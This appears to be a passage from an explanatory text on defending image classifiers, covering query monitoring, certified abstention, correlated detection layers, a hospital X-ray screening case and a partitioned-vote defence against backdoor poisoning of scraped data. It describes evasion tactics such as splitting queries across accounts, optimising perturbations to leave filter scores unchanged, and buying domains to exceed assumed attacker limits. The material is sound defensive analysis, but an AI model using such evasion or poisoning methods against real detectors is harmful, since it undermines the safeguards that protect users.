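Query monitoring tries to detect an attacker's search for a working attack rather than the finished attack. The system stores a compact fingerprint of each recent image and raises an alarm when too many are nearly identical. The earlier tests of stateful detection showed that this can stop standard query-based attacks. However, NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which leaves the system less to detect. An attacker who spreads 1,000 queries over 100 accounts sends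 only ten from each, so the system has to compare images across accounts. That requires storing information about every user's images. The system may also raise a false alarm when someone uploads many similar holiday photos.

### Abstaining and asking a person

A system that may decline to answer can use robustness certificates to filter its inputs, answering only when it can certify that its label stays the same within a distance $r$ of the image it received. Tramèr shows that this protects against changes of up to $2r$ when the original image also has a certificate. If the altered image has one too, the point halfway between the two images lies within $r$ of both, so they must share a label. If it doesn't, the system abstains. But the system also abstains on normal images without a certificate. With the MNIST figures at $r=0.75$, it would answer correctly on only 69% of ordinary digits.

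Human review works when people can see the anomaly or get more information, for instance by asking for a new picture. According to NIST, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, including masks and pictures of other people. A reviewer can often recognise a mask but would probably approve an image with an invisible change, so a suspected adversarial example should go to a check that doesn't depend on looking at the image. Reviewers can also handle only a limited number of cases, and because anomalies are rare, they spend most of their time on false alarms.

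### When layers fail together

Suppose three filters each miss 20% of anomalies. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of anomalies get past all three. But if the filters all use features from the same encoder, and 10% of anomalies look normal in those features, at least 10% get past all three, even though each filter can still have a miss rate of 20%. The combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of the three filters' rates if their false alarms mostly fall on different images.

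A defender can test whether detection layers share blind spots by running every layer on the same anomalies and measuring the fraction that all of them miss. If that fraction is far above the product of the layers' separate miss rates, they do.

Layers that an attacker can study are weaker still, because the attacker can search for an image that satisfies them all. Suppose the model and ten filters are all linear, with unrelated weights, and the attacker has a fixed Euclidean limit. The attacker can choose a change that leaves all ten filter scores exactly as they were. In 3,072 dimensions, this typically keeps

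$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac{10}{3072}}\approx 99.8\%$$

of the change's effect on the model. Real filters are not linear and often respond to the same features as the model, so evading them costs more than this. NIST describes the same tactic in systems that combine model updates from many clients, where attackers got past filters for malicious updates by adding constraints to their own optimisation.

Layers of defence add the most protection when getting past one does not help an attacker get past the next. A second camera, a limit on attempts, a record of origin and a vote among separately trained models each pose a different problem for the attacker. A second anomaly score on the same features mostly adds one more condition to the attacker's search for an input that passes.

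### A hospital that screens scans

A hospital wants to check chest X-rays before a diagnostic model reads them. Four machines each produce 100 scans a day and send them over a closed network, so the hospital assumes that any faults are natural rather than caused by an attacker. The rates below are illustrative. On average, two scans a day have a fault that could mislead the model. Of these, 1.5 are gross, such as the wrong body part or heavy motion blur, and 0.5 are subtle, such as a faint streak across one lung.

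The hospital scores scans by their distance from normal ones in a pretrained encoder's feature space. It adds a score for small patches because a streak changes few pixels. Technicians can check about 15 scans a day, so the hospital uses 5,000 held-out normal scans to set the combined threshold for a 2% false positive rate. This gives about eight false alarms a day.

It then tests the detector on 300 examples of each group of faults, collected from old records or staged with a test object. If the detector catches 98% of the gross faults and 40% of the subtle ones, it would miss about 11 gross faults and 110 subtle ones a year. With only 300 examples of gross faults, their true miss rate could plausibly be about 4%, or some 24 a year.

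On these figures, the detector can be the main safeguard against gross faults. A flagged scan goes to a technician, who repeats it or sends it to a radiologist without the model's answer. For subtle faults, the detector can only provide alerts, so a radiologist has to keep reading every scan. To catch slow drift, a daily test compares the average score of each machine's last 400 scans with a threshold set from past averages. If the scores are nearly independent, the test would almost certainly catch a shift of 0.3 standard deviations within four days, after up to 400 affected scans.

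The detector may flag patients with implants or unusual anatomy more often than other patients and delay their results, so the hospital should measure the false positive rate for each such group.

Several findings should reopen the decision:

- Radiologists find more than two missed gross faults in a month, about twice the expected number.
- The hospital installs a new machine or starts scanning children. It should then collect new normal scans before relying on the old threshold.
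- Managers propose that radiologists stop reading scans the model calls normal. The 110 missed subtle faults would then lose their other safeguard.
- Outsiders can submit scans, for instance to support an insurance claim. The assumption of no attacker then fails.

### A team that filters scraped images

A team is collecting two million labelled images in 20 categories from 50,000 websites to train a classifier. It assumes an attacker who knows its methods, controls up to ten of the websites and can plant 300 images to create a backdoor. The attacker cannot change the training code.

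The team first considers an outlier screen. Each category holds 100,000 images, which an encoder trained on trusted data describes by 1,000 features. Even under the ideal conditions of the earlier spectral calculation, 300 poisoned images in one category affect the direction of greatest variation only if their features shift by more than

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{100{,}000\times1{,}000}}{300}\right)^{1/2}\approx5.8$$

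standard deviations. An attacker who can make the backdoor work with a smaller shift passes the screen. There is also a more basic obstacle. According to NIST, Khaddaj and colleagues showed that backdoors cannot be told apart from natural features without some assumption about the attack. Yang and colleagues found that the poisoned images that made an attack work were not those with the highest loss either, so discarding hard examples removes more clean images than harmful ones.

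The team therefore uses the screen, which takes little compute, against crude attacks and relies on a vote for the rest. It assigns each website to one of 50 models, which gives each model about 40,000 images. At deployment, it treats an answer as protected only if the winning label leads by at least 21 votes. The certificate is then at least 10, which matches the assumed number of hostile websites. The guarantee covers removing hostile websites as well as adding them, so the team can compute it from models that may already be poisoned. If the lead is large enough, models trained without the hostile websites would have given the same answer. This includes images that carry a trigger, unless, as Wang and Feizi point out, the trigger would also fool clean models.

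The team has to run the outlier screen separately inside each part of the data. If it fits the screen to all the data, one poisoned website can change which clean images the screen discards, and so change many of the 50 training sets at once. The certificate would no longer hold. For the same reason, the team must not train the shared encoder on the scraped images.

Suppose tests show that 70% of normal images get a correct answer with a lead of at least 21 votes, and that the vote's overall accuracy is 3 points below a single model's. The system may act automatically on answers with a lead that large, but should send consequential decisions about the others to a person. An attacker can exceed the assumed limit on attacker-controlled websites by buying 30 cheap domains, or by using many accounts on a photo-sharing site if the team counts each account as a separate website. Treating the whole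 photo-sharing site as one source prevents the second attack from exceeding the limit, but may put a large share of the data into one model.

The choice depends on how much an attack would cost and how much harm it could do. If the team finds coordinated uploads from more than ten websites, it should require a larger lead or restrict collection to older, established sites. If too few answers reach the required lead, it can use fewer models with more data each, though this lowers the largest possible certificate. If it can license enough images from suppliers that record where each image came from, a single model trained on those may be safer and more accurate than a vote among models trained on scraped data.
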